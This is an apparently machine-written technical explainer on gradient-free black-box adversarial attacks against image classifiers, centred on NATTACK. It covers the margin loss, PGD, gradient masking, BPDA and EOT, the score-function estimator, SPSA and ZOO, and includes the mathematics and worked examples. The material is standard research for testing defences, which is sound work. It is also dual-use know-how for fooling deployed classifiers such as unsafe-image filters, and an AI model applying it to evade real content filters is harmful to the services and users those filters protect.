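# Black-box adversarial attacks without gradients: NATTACK and the learning of adversarial distributions

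## Adversarial examples, black-box access and gradient masking

A gradient-free black-box attack is a way to make an image classifier give a wrong answer when the attacker can only submit images and read the results. The attacker starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly, tries many slightly altered copies, and uses the returned scores to decide what to try next. Some of these attacks learn a probability distribution over altered copies, so that a random sample from it will probably fool the classifier. The best-known example is NATTACK, which Li, Li and colleagues presented in *N ATTACK* (2019).

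Black-box attacks show what an outsider could do to a commercial image-recognition service, and researchers also use them to check defences. The usual attacks follow the classifier's gradients, the slopes of its output with respect to its input. If a defence stops those attacks but fails against one that needs no gradients, it may only have made the gradients unusable without fixing the classifier's errors.

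### Classifiers, adversarial examples and the perturbation ball

An image classifier is a function $F$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The image is represented as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, so it consists of 3,072 numbers. A neural network's last layer produces raw scores $Z(x)$, called logits. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to one, and the predicted label is the class with the largest number.

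An adversarial example is an input $x'$ that differs from a correctly classified image $x$ by a small, bounded amount and that the classifier mislabels. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do; in a targeted attack the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, which is harder. The bound defines the perturbation ball, the set of images within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original:

$$S = \{x' : \|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

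The literature mostly uses two distances, both of which Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in terms of pixels in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any pixel value. The $\ell_2$ distance, or Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the common $\ell_\infty$ bound of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker shift every colour value in the image by up to 8 steps. A value of 128 can become anything from 120 to 136. Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white is a change of 1 under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$, but shifting all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is a change of only 0.031 under $\ell_\infty$ and about 1.7 under $\ell_2$. Carlini and Wagner do not regard either distance as a perfect measure of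 what people notice.

Papers report either the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified images that the attack causes the classifier to get wrong, or robust accuracy, which is the share of all images that the classifier still gets right under attack. As Carlini and Wagner point out, an attack can only give an upper bound on robustness, because a better attack might cause more errors; a lower bound requires a proof.

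### The margin loss and projected gradient descent

To search the ball, an attacker needs a number that measures how close the classifier is to a mistake. NATTACK and many other attacks use the margin loss. For an image whose correct class is $y$, Li and colleagues write it as

$$f(x') = \max\Bigl(0,\ \log F(x')_y - \max_{c \neq y} \log F(x')_c\Bigr)$$

The loss is the gap between the log-probabilities of the correct class and the most probable other class, cut off at zero. Suppose the classifier gives "cat", the correct class, a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.2. The loss is then $\log(0.7/0.2)$, about 1.25. If a changed image brings "cat" down to 0.40 and "dog" up to 0.45, the loss is zero and the attack has succeeded. Softmax divides the exponential of every logit by the same sum, which cancels in the subtraction, so the gap between log-probabilities equals the gap between logits. An attacker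 who sees only probabilities can therefore compute the same loss as one who sees the logits.

The margin loss comes from Carlini and Wagner, who used a targeted version of it. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), it is preferable to the usual training loss because it is zero once the classifier outputs the attacker's label, so the rest of the optimization can go toward shrinking the change to the image.

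Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to optimize such a loss when the attacker can compute gradients. It starts at the original image or a random point in the ball and repeats three steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image by backpropagation, which works backwards through the network one layer at a time. The result is one slope for each colour value.
2. Move every colour value by a small fixed amount $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its slope.
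3. Project the result back into the ball. For an $\ell_\infty$ ball this means clipping any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original.

With the margin loss, which the attacker wants to lower, one round is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_S\bigl(x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla f(x_t))\bigr)$$

where $\Pi_S$ stands for the projection. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write a plus sign instead, because they raise the training loss of the correct label. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

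They also built a defence from it. Adversarial training uses PGD to find a damaging perturbation $\delta$ for each training image and then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to classify the perturbed image correctly:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta}\ L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Bigr]$$

where $\delta$ ranges over the allowed perturbations. The conjecture about PGD presupposes gradients that lead somewhere useful. A defence can remove that condition without removing a single adversarial example.

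### What the attacker can see

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and justifies this strong assumption as a way to test a system against the worst case. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs.

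Black-box attacks differ in how much of the model's output the attacker can see. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the class scores and can compute the margin loss directly. In a label-only attack, which NIST calls decision-based, the attacker sees only the predicted label, and so sees no change until the label flips. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom et al., 2018) gives commercial examples of both. A Clarifai service for detecting unsafe images returned a probability, while Google Photos attached labels without scores. Google Cloud Vision fell in between, returning scores that did not sum to one for a few top classes.

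All of these are query attacks, which search for adversarial images using the target's outputs as feedback. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead trains a substitute model, often on the target's outputs for sample inputs, runs a white-box attack on the substitute, and submits the resulting images to the target. In their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) note that imitating a very large model this way takes enormous amounts of data and computation. Ilyas and colleagues add that the images do not always fool the target, especially in targeted attacks. A transfer attack is also not gradient-free, because it uses the substitute's gradients. NATTACK is a score-based query attack and needs no substitute.

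### Gradient masking

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes how rounding makes heavily quantised networks, which store their numbers at low precision, look safer than they are. The rounding function is shaped like a staircase, with flat steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. A simple gradient attack fails because the gradient doesn't show which way to move, even though the function does change from step to step.

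Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist near the original input. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) coined "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defence's design. They distinguished shattered, stochastic (random), and vanishing or exploding gradients.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, typically because some operation in the defence has no usable derivative. In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) replaced each colour value with a string of bits. With ten levels, the $k$-th bit is 1 if the value exceeds $k/10$, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the string unchanged, while raising it to 0.71 flips the seventh bit. An earlier workshop version acknowledges that attackers cannot backpropagate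 through this step. The researchers therefore designed their own white-box attack for such inputs and trained the network against it. They reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%.

**Random gradients** come from defences that make random choices each time they classify an image. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, resized each 299 × 299 image to a random size of up to 330 × 330, then placed it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame of zeros. That gives 12,528 possible patterns, and a gradient computed for one pattern may be wrong for the next. Carlini and Wagner's attack cut the accuracy of an undefended network, Inception-v3, from 100% to 0% on the chosen images. With the random layers added in front, its accuracy on the same adversarial images was 96.9%. The attacker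 in that test did not know the layers existed. Xie and colleagues also tried attackers who did know, but dismissed an attack on all the patterns at once as "computationally impossible".

**Vanishing gradients** arise in very deep computations, where the gradient shrinks at each stage as it is passed backwards. *PixelDefend* (2017) describes a defence that cleans an image before classifying it. A generative model trained on unaltered pictures replaces each colour value in turn with the most probable value within a set range, which takes 3,072 successive steps for a CIFAR-10 image. *PixelDefend* also reports an attack on the whole process, unrolled into one long network. The gradients vanished, and after about ten hours of computing for 100 images, the attack returned the originals unchanged. The paper presents this as evidence that adversarial examples against the combined system are hard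 to find.

Masking can also arise by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports zero gradients in ordinary networks trained on voting datasets. The networks had become so confident that they often output exactly 1 and 0, and limited numerical precision reduced the gradients to zero. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. Against one of them, an attack worked about as well when random noise replaced the defence's gradient, which suggests that the gradient carried little information.

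### BPDA and EOT: repairing the gradient

Athalye and colleagues answered shattered gradients with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the defended model forwards exactly as it is, but on the way back replaces the troublesome part with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If a cleaning step $g$ returns an image close to its input, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which amounts to taking the gradient of the bare classifier at the cleaned image:

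$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x = g(\hat{x})}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the current image. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little. The stand-in has to suit the defence. The identity will not do for thermometer encoding, which turns one number into a string of bits, so Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp, $\min(\max(x - k/l, 0), 1)$ for the $k$-th of $l$ levels. Using the smooth version in both directions failed completely against PixelDefend and worked far less well against thermometer encoding.

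For random defences they used Expectation over Transformation, or EOT, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues had introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) for a different purpose. That work sought objects that fool a classifier from many angles, and produced a 3D-printed turtle that the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Against a random defence, the attacker draws $n$ transformations $t_1, \dots, t_n$ at random, computes a gradient through each, and takes the mean. This approximates the gradient of the classifier's average output:

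$$\nabla_x \bar{f}(x) \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

where $\bar{f}(x)$ is the output averaged over all the transformations the defence might apply.

Here, too, the attacker must know the defence, because the draws must use the same kind of randomness, such as random resizing or random deletion of neurons. The attacker also needs enough draws. If one of the random operations has no derivative, the attacker must combine EOT with BPDA. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a defence that applies randomly chosen transformations in random order and that withstood EOT with 10 or 40 draws per step. This could mean that the defence is robust, or that the attack used too few draws for so many possible sequences of transformations.

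### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues tested these repairs on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They chose defences whose authors claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, and attacked each within the limits those authors had set. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

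| Defence | Type of obfuscated gradient | Dataset | Bound | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, partly random | ImageNet | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Random | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
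| Random resizing and padding | Random | ImageNet | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 55% |
| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | 15% |

The datasets differ greatly in difficulty, so the rows are not a ranking. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is by far the easiest. The figures for thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend show each defence without added adversarial training. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a way of detecting adversarial examples, and its developers told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defence.

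Thermometer encoding not only fell to 0% accuracy under attack but also made adversarial training less effective. With both defenses, the network kept 30% accuracy, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. It had trained against a weak attack, which did not prepare it for a stronger one. The original evaluation already contained a sign of this weakness, since adversarial images transferred from another model reduced accuracy more than the white-box attack did.

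Exposing each of these failures took expert work. Someone had to find the part of the defence that broke the gradient, choose a substitute for it or a way of sampling it, and sometimes fix numerical faults. The researchers who proposed the defences had considered stronger attacks but set them aside, in one case because there were too many random patterns and in another because the unrolled network was too deep. An attack that needs only the model's output scores avoids this tailoring because it doesn't backpropagate through the model. Li and colleagues presented NATTACK as a single algorithm that needs no tailoring to each defence, and tested it on 13 defences.

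## How averaging a loss over random samples gives a direction without gradients

A gradient attack measures how the loss changes when a single image moves a tiny distance. A gradient-free attack can instead average the loss over images drawn from a random distribution and estimate how that average changes when the distribution shifts. The average can have a slope even where the loss itself is flat or jumps, and the attacker can estimate that slope using only the scores the model returns.

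The method comes from natural evolution strategies, which Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues first published in 2008 and set out in full in *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011). Older evolution strategies, from the 1960s and 1970s, evaluate a batch of candidate solutions, keep the best and mutate them to make the next batch. Wierstra and colleagues replaced the surviving candidates with a probability distribution and adjusted its parameters.

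### The smoothed objective

Let $f$ be the loss that the attacker wants to lower, such as the margin loss. Let $\pi(z \mid \theta)$ be the search distribution, the probability density from which the attack draws the inputs it tries. The parameters $\theta$ fix its position and shape; for a Gaussian they are the mean and the covariance. The smoothed objective is the expected loss of a random draw:

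$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}[f(z)] = \int f(z)\,\pi(z \mid \theta)\,dz$$

The attacker now optimizes $\theta$ instead of an individual image. A small shift of the distribution changes the weight of every point only slightly, so a sudden jump in $f$ becomes a gradual change in $J$. *Variational Optimization* (Staines and Barber, 2012) shows that $J$ has a gradient when the product $f\pi$ has a finite integral and a derivative with respect to $\theta$, and that derivative stays below some function with a finite integral. $f$ doesn't need a derivative, so it may be a step function or a function of discrete inputs.

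### The score-function estimator

The gradient of $J$ follows in a few lines:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J(\theta) &= \nabla_\theta \int f(z)\,\pi(z \mid \theta)\,dz \\
&= \int f(z)\,\nabla_\theta \pi(z \mid \theta)\,dz \\
&= \int f(z)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(z \mid \theta)}{\pi(z \mid \theta)}\,\pi(z \mid \theta)\,dz \\
&= \int f(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(z \mid \theta)\;\pi(z \mid \theta)\,dz \\
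&= \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\bigl[f(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(z \mid \theta)\bigr]
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line moves the gradient inside the integral. Because $f(z)$ does not depend on $\theta$, the gradient acts only on the density. The third line multiplies and divides by $\pi$, which puts the density back as a weight. The fourth uses the rule that the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative divided by the function. The last line recognises the integral as an average over the search distribution, and anyone can approximate an average by sampling:

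$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(z_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(z_i \mid \theta)$$

Statisticians call $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ the score, hence the name "score-function estimator". This score is unrelated to the class scores that a classifier returns. The attacker gets $f(z_i)$ by submitting $z_i$ to the classifier and computes $\nabla_\theta \log \pi$ from a density the attacker chose, so the formula requires no derivative of the classifier.

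Most attacks use a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and adjust only the mean. The logarithm of its density is then $-\|z-\mu\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to $\mu$ is $(z-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Writing each sample as $z_i = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is standard normal noise, turns this into $\varepsilon_i/\sigma$, and the estimate becomes

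$$\nabla_\mu J \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(\mu + \sigma\varepsilon_i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

The attacker multiplies each random displacement by the loss at the point it reaches, then adds the results. Displacements toward higher loss get more weight, so the sum points toward higher loss on average, and the attacker moves the mean in the opposite direction.

### Natural and plain gradients

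Wierstra and colleagues found this gradient unstable when they adjusted the width $\sigma$ as well as the mean, and did not recommend following it unmodified. To settle on the minimum of a function such as $z^2$, the distribution has to become narrow, but the typical step is proportional to $1/\sigma$ and so grows as $\sigma$ shrinks. Eventually a large step moves the distribution far from the minimum and the search starts again. A smaller learning rate or a larger sample only delays this.

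Their remedy was the natural gradient. A plain gradient step limits how far the parameters move, whereas a natural gradient step limits how much the distribution changes, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In practice this means multiplying the plain gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix $F$:

$$\tilde\nabla_\theta J = F^{-1}\nabla_\theta J, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi^{\top}\bigr]$$

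The literature on black-box attacks uses the name "natural evolution strategies" (NES) for the plain update, which omits the natural gradient, as Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2020) point out in a footnote in *AdvFlow*. The best-known example is the attack of Ilyas and colleagues, usually called the NES attack. It estimates the gradient at the current image by Gaussian sampling and uses the sign of this estimate in PGD.

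For these attacks the omission hardly matters. With a fixed variance the score is $\varepsilon/\sigma$, so

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\frac{\varepsilon^{\top}}{\sigma}\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} I, \qquad \tilde\nabla_\mu J = \sigma^2\,\nabla_\mu J$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The two gradients point the same way and differ only by the factor $\sigma^2$. As Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, observe, this changes only the step size. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign loses even that difference. The instability that Wierstra and colleagues described cannot arise either, since it needs a shrinking $\sigma$. The drawback of a fixed $\sigma$ is that the attack cannot narrow its samples as it closes in on a minimum.

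### A loss with no slope

Consider a loss of one variable that equals 1 while $x$ is below 1 and 0 from there on. At $x = 0$ its derivative is zero, so a gradient attack has nothing to follow. With samples from a Gaussian of mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the smoothed loss is the probability that a sample falls short of the threshold:

$$J(\mu) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad J'(\mu) = -\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

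Here $\varphi$ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ is the area under it to the left of a given point. Staines and Barber use a very similar step function to show that a non-differentiable objective can have a differentiable average. With the mean at 0, everything depends on how wide the samples spread:

| $\sigma$ | Smoothed loss | Slope at 0 | Share of samples past the threshold |
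|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.691 | −0.176 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.841 | −0.242 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 0.977 | −0.108 | 2.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.99997 | −0.0005 | 0.003% |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | about −10⁻²¹ | about 10⁻²³ of one sample |

At $\sigma = 0.5$ the threshold is two standard deviations away. About one sample in 44 crosses it and has a loss of 0, which is enough for the average to point to the right. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the threshold is ten standard deviations away and no realistic number of samples will cross it, so the slope, though not exactly zero, is zero in practice. Smoothing therefore gives a usable slope only when the threshold is within roughly the width of the samples. Making the samples too wide also weakens the signal, because the slope is steepest when $\sigma$ equals the distance to the threshold and flattens beyond that.

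In an image, the relevant width is the spread along the direction in which the loss changes. For this kind of Gaussian, that spread is $\sigma$ in every direction. Attacks often use a very small $\sigma$. Roith and colleagues ran the NES attack with $\sigma = 0.001$, about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 colour scale. Under a ten-level thermometer encoding, a colour value of 0.66 is 0.04 below the next threshold, which is 40 standard deviations at $\sigma = 0.001$ but less than half of one at $\sigma = 0.1$. Some of an image's thousands of colour values will lie close to a threshold, so narrow sampling may still find a faint signal, but it will miss most of the encoding's steps.

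Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, tested the effect of sampling width on artificial two-dimensional landscapes, where the aim was to climb. One landscape had a flat gap with zero reward and no gradient, and higher ground on the far side. Sampling with $\sigma = 0.18$ crossed the gap. Narrower sampling stopped at the edge, and so did a method that estimated the local gradient from tiny changes. With enough momentum, the local method crossed the gap, but it also went over the edge in a control landscape with nothing beyond the drop. Wide sampling did not go over that edge, because no sample from the other side gave a good result.

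An attacker with white-box access might hope to get the same benefit by averaging ordinary gradients over random samples. For a smooth loss this works, because of Stein's identity:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}[f(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla f(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon)]$$

Averaging the derivatives fails for the step function. The derivative is zero at almost every sample, so the average is zero, even though the smoothed loss has a slope of −0.108. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) demonstrates this bias in simulated physical systems, where contact between objects causes jumps, and shows that estimates from function values remain unbiased, though often noisy.

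Replacing the jump with a steep ramp does not help much. If the loss fell from 1 to 0 over a distance of 0.001, the ramp's slope would be −1,000, but with $\sigma = 0.5$ only about one sample in 9,000 would land on it. The average sampled gradient would be correct in expectation but zero in almost every batch. This is also why EOT, which averages gradients over a defence's randomness, cannot repair a shattered gradient without BPDA.

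### Reducing the noise

The basic estimator is very noisy. Suppose the loss is 5 at every image near the current one, so the true slope is zero. The estimate for each colour value is then $5/\sigma$ times an average of random numbers. With $\sigma = 0.001$ and 50 samples, it is around 700, positive or negative.

Bird, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Stochastic Variational Optimization*, calculated the variance of the estimate for smooth losses and found that it contains the term $f^2/(n\sigma^2)$. An attacker who wants the gradient of $f$ itself has reason to choose a small $\sigma$, because the estimate's bias is proportional to $\sigma^2$, but the variance grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. Bird and colleagues describe two ways to remove this term.

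**Antithetic sampling** draws the noise in opposite pairs. For each $\varepsilon_i$ the attacker also tries $-\varepsilon_i$, and uses only the difference in loss:

$$\nabla_\mu J \approx \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i\,\bigl[f(\mu+\sigma\varepsilon_i) - f(\mu-\sigma\varepsilon_i)\bigr]$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, so the estimate takes $2n$ queries. If the loss is 5 at both points in a pair, their contributions cancel. The NES attack samples in pairs like this.

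**A baseline** is a number $b$ that the attacker subtracts from every loss. Since the noise averages zero, the subtraction leaves the expected estimate unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}[(f-b)\,\varepsilon] = \mathbb{E}[f\varepsilon] - b\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] = \mathbb{E}[f\varepsilon]$$

Bird and colleagues use the loss at the centre, $f(\mu)$, as the baseline. This needs one extra query for the whole batch, whereas pairing needs an extra query for every noise vector. Pairing also cancels the effects of curvature, which a baseline leaves in, but they found that the two performed about equally well in practice.

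The step function gives a similar result. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and 50 queries, the basic estimate has a standard error of about 0.26, more than twice the slope of 0.108 being estimated. Either pairing or a baseline of 1 reduces the standard error to about 0.10. In roughly a third of such batches, no sample crosses the threshold, so the basic estimate is pure noise and the other two are exactly zero.

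Other variants also rescale the losses. In NATTACK, Li and colleagues subtract the batch's mean loss from each loss and divide by the batch's standard deviation. Wierstra and colleagues replaced the raw losses with weights based on rank, so that only their order matters. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* (Sun, Schaul and colleagues, 2012) added optimal baselines.

### SPSA and ZOO

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, is an older optimizer that Spall introduced in 1992. It changes every coordinate at once, like Gaussian sampling, but by a fixed amount in a random direction. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, turned it into an attack on image classifiers. Each round has four steps:

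1. Draw $n$ vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, each with one random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, for every colour value.
2. For each vector, query the loss at $x + \delta v_i$ and $x - \delta v_i$, where $\delta$ is a small fixed distance.
3. Divide the difference between the two losses by $2\delta$, and then by each entry of $v_i$ to get an estimate for that colour value.
4. Average the $n$ estimates, take a step against the result, and project back into the perturbation ball.

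The loss $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ has gradient $(3, 1)$. If SPSA perturbs both coordinates with the same sign, its estimate is $(4, 4)$; if the signs differ, it is $(2, -2)$. Both estimates are wrong because a single pair of queries cannot separate the effects of the two coordinates. But the two cases are equally likely, and their average is the gradient, $(3, 1)$.

Dividing by $+1$ or $-1$ is the same as multiplying by it, so SPSA's formula is the antithetic sampling formula with random signs in place of Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise can't replace the signs in SPSA, because SPSA divides by its random numbers, and Gaussian numbers are often so close to zero that the result would have no finite average. For smooth losses, Bird and colleagues calculate the same bias for both methods and a slightly lower variance for SPSA. Cao (2014), in *Non-Bernoulli Perturbation Distributions for Small Samples in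 Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation*, notes that random signs are provably optimal in the long run but may not be in short runs.

SPSA and Gaussian sampling differ when the loss is a staircase. SPSA moves each colour value by exactly $\delta$, so a value 0.04 below a threshold crosses it only if $\delta$ is at least 0.04. A Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.02$ would push that value across in 2.3% of samples. If the loss depends on the combined effect of many colour values, the difference largely disappears, because a sum of many random signs is close to Gaussian. Uesato and colleagues also tried the NES attack and ZOO, and concluded that the choice of gradient-free optimizer was relatively unimportant.

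ZOO, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, takes the coordinates one at a time. It raises and lowers a single colour value by a small amount $h$ and computes

$$g_j = \frac{f(x + h e_j) - f(x - h e_j)}{2h}$$

where $e_j$ is a vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. For a smooth loss each slope is nearly exact, without sampling noise. But every slope takes two queries. The Inception-v3 network takes images with 268,203 colour values, so one complete gradient costs 536,406 queries. Chen and colleagues therefore update a small batch of colour values at a time, and choose the ones likely to matter most.

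| | Change in each trial | Queries | Error for a smooth loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian pairs | Every value, by a random normal amount | 2 per pair | Random; falls with more pairs |
| SPSA | Every value, by $+\delta$ or $-\delta$ | 2 per pair | Random; falls with more pairs |
| ZOO | One value, by $+h$ and $-h$ | 2 per colour value | Almost none |

Ilyas and colleagues describe their estimator as finite differences along random Gaussian directions. That is accurate when $\sigma$ is tiny, because all three methods then estimate the gradient of the loss at one point. None of them finds a useful direction if the loss is flat there. Wide Gaussian sampling estimates the slope of the average loss over the sampled region, which is why it has an advantage on a flat or broken loss.

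### What smoothing gives up

An average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it, so for every search distribution

$$\min_x f(x) \le J(\theta)$$

The smoothed loss is an average, so when it is low, at least one input has a loss at least as low. It can still be high when a few inputs have a very low loss, if many others have a high one.

Suppose the loss is 1 everywhere except in a pocket 0.02 wide, where it is 0. A Gaussian with $\sigma = 0.5$ centred on the pocket puts only 1.6% of its samples inside, so the smoothed loss is 0.984. If a wide region elsewhere had a loss of 0.9, its smoothed loss would be lower, even though it contains no adversarial example. With $\sigma = 0.01$ the smoothed loss over the pocket falls to 0.32, but a Gaussian that narrow would almost never put a sample in the pocket if it started far away.

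For a smooth loss, Bird and colleagues express the cost as an approximation:

$$J(\mu) \approx f(\mu) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{trace}(H)$$

The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of $f$, and its trace is the sum of the second derivatives along each coordinate. These are large at a sharp minimum, so smoothing raises a sharp minimum more than a broad one.

Lehman and colleagues produced the same effect in their artificial landscapes. One was a hill with its summit replaced by a hole of zero reward. Sampling with $\sigma = 0.16$ centred the distribution on the hole, the worst place for a single point, because most samples landed on the high ring around it. In another landscape, the reward rose along a path that steadily narrowed. Sampling with $\sigma = 0.12$ could not get far along this path, but a local gradient method followed it to the end.

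One compromise is to start with widely spread samples and gradually narrow the spread. Staines and Barber did this on regression problems, starting with a variance of 0.1 and multiplying it by 0.9 at each iteration. Bird and colleagues learned $\sigma$ along with the mean, and on a simple quadratic loss the optimizer found the minimum faster and with less noise. They caution that this example was favourable because its minimum loss was zero, which makes the noise term $f^2/\sigma^2$ less harmful near the solution.

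The preference for broad regions is less of a drawback when the goal is a whole distribution of adversarial examples. The margin loss is cut off at zero, so an average of exactly zero would mean that practically every sample fools the classifier. An average close to zero is weaker evidence, because every sample could have a loss of 0.01 and none would be adversarial. The attacker still has to draw samples and check their labels.

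## How NATTACK learns a distribution of adversarial examples

NATTACK smooths the loss separately for each image it attacks. It learns the mean of a Gaussian and converts its samples into altered copies of the image that stay inside the perturbation ball. It adjusts the mean to lower the average margin loss of these copies. Li and colleagues reason that once the average is low, a random sample will probably fool the classifier.

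### From a random vector to an image in the ball

A Gaussian sample can take any value, but a colour value must lie between 0 and 1 and within $\varepsilon$ of the original. NATTACK meets both conditions in three steps.

1. Draw a vector $z$ from a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate.
2. Squash each coordinate into the valid range with $g(z) = \tfrac12(\tanh(z) + 1)$. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so $g$ runs from 0 to 1.
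3. Subtract the original image $x$, clip every difference to between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and add the result back to $x$.

Together these steps give

$$x' = x + \max\bigl(-\varepsilon,\ \min(g(z) - x,\ \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

For an $\ell_2$ ball, the third step instead shrinks the whole difference in proportion whenever it is too long.

The formulas printed in the paper contain two slips. In one, the clip function limits only increases, so a colour value of 0.5 could fall to 0. It must also limit decreases, as it does above.

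The other slip concerns the inverse of $g$, which the attacker needs to centre the Gaussian on the original image. The correct starting point is $\mu = \mathrm{artanh}(2x - 1)$, but the paper prints arctan instead of artanh. For a colour value of 0.9, artanh gives 1.10, which $g$ turns back into 0.9. Arctan gives 0.67, which $g$ turns into 0.79, an error of 0.11 and more than three times the usual bound of 0.031. Since $\mathrm{artanh}(2x - 1)$ is infinite for pure black and pure white, an implementation must first move those values slightly inward.

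The tanh step also changes how far the noise moves each colour value. The slope of $g$ at colour value $x$ is $2x(1-x)$, so with $\sigma = 0.1$ the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05 at mid-grey, 0.018 at 0.9 and 0.002 at 0.99. In a ball of radius 0.031, more than half of the samples for a mid-grey value fall outside before clipping, which moves them to the boundary. The distribution of $x'$ therefore has no ordinary density. The score-function estimator still works because the attacker differentiates the density of $z$, which is still Gaussian.

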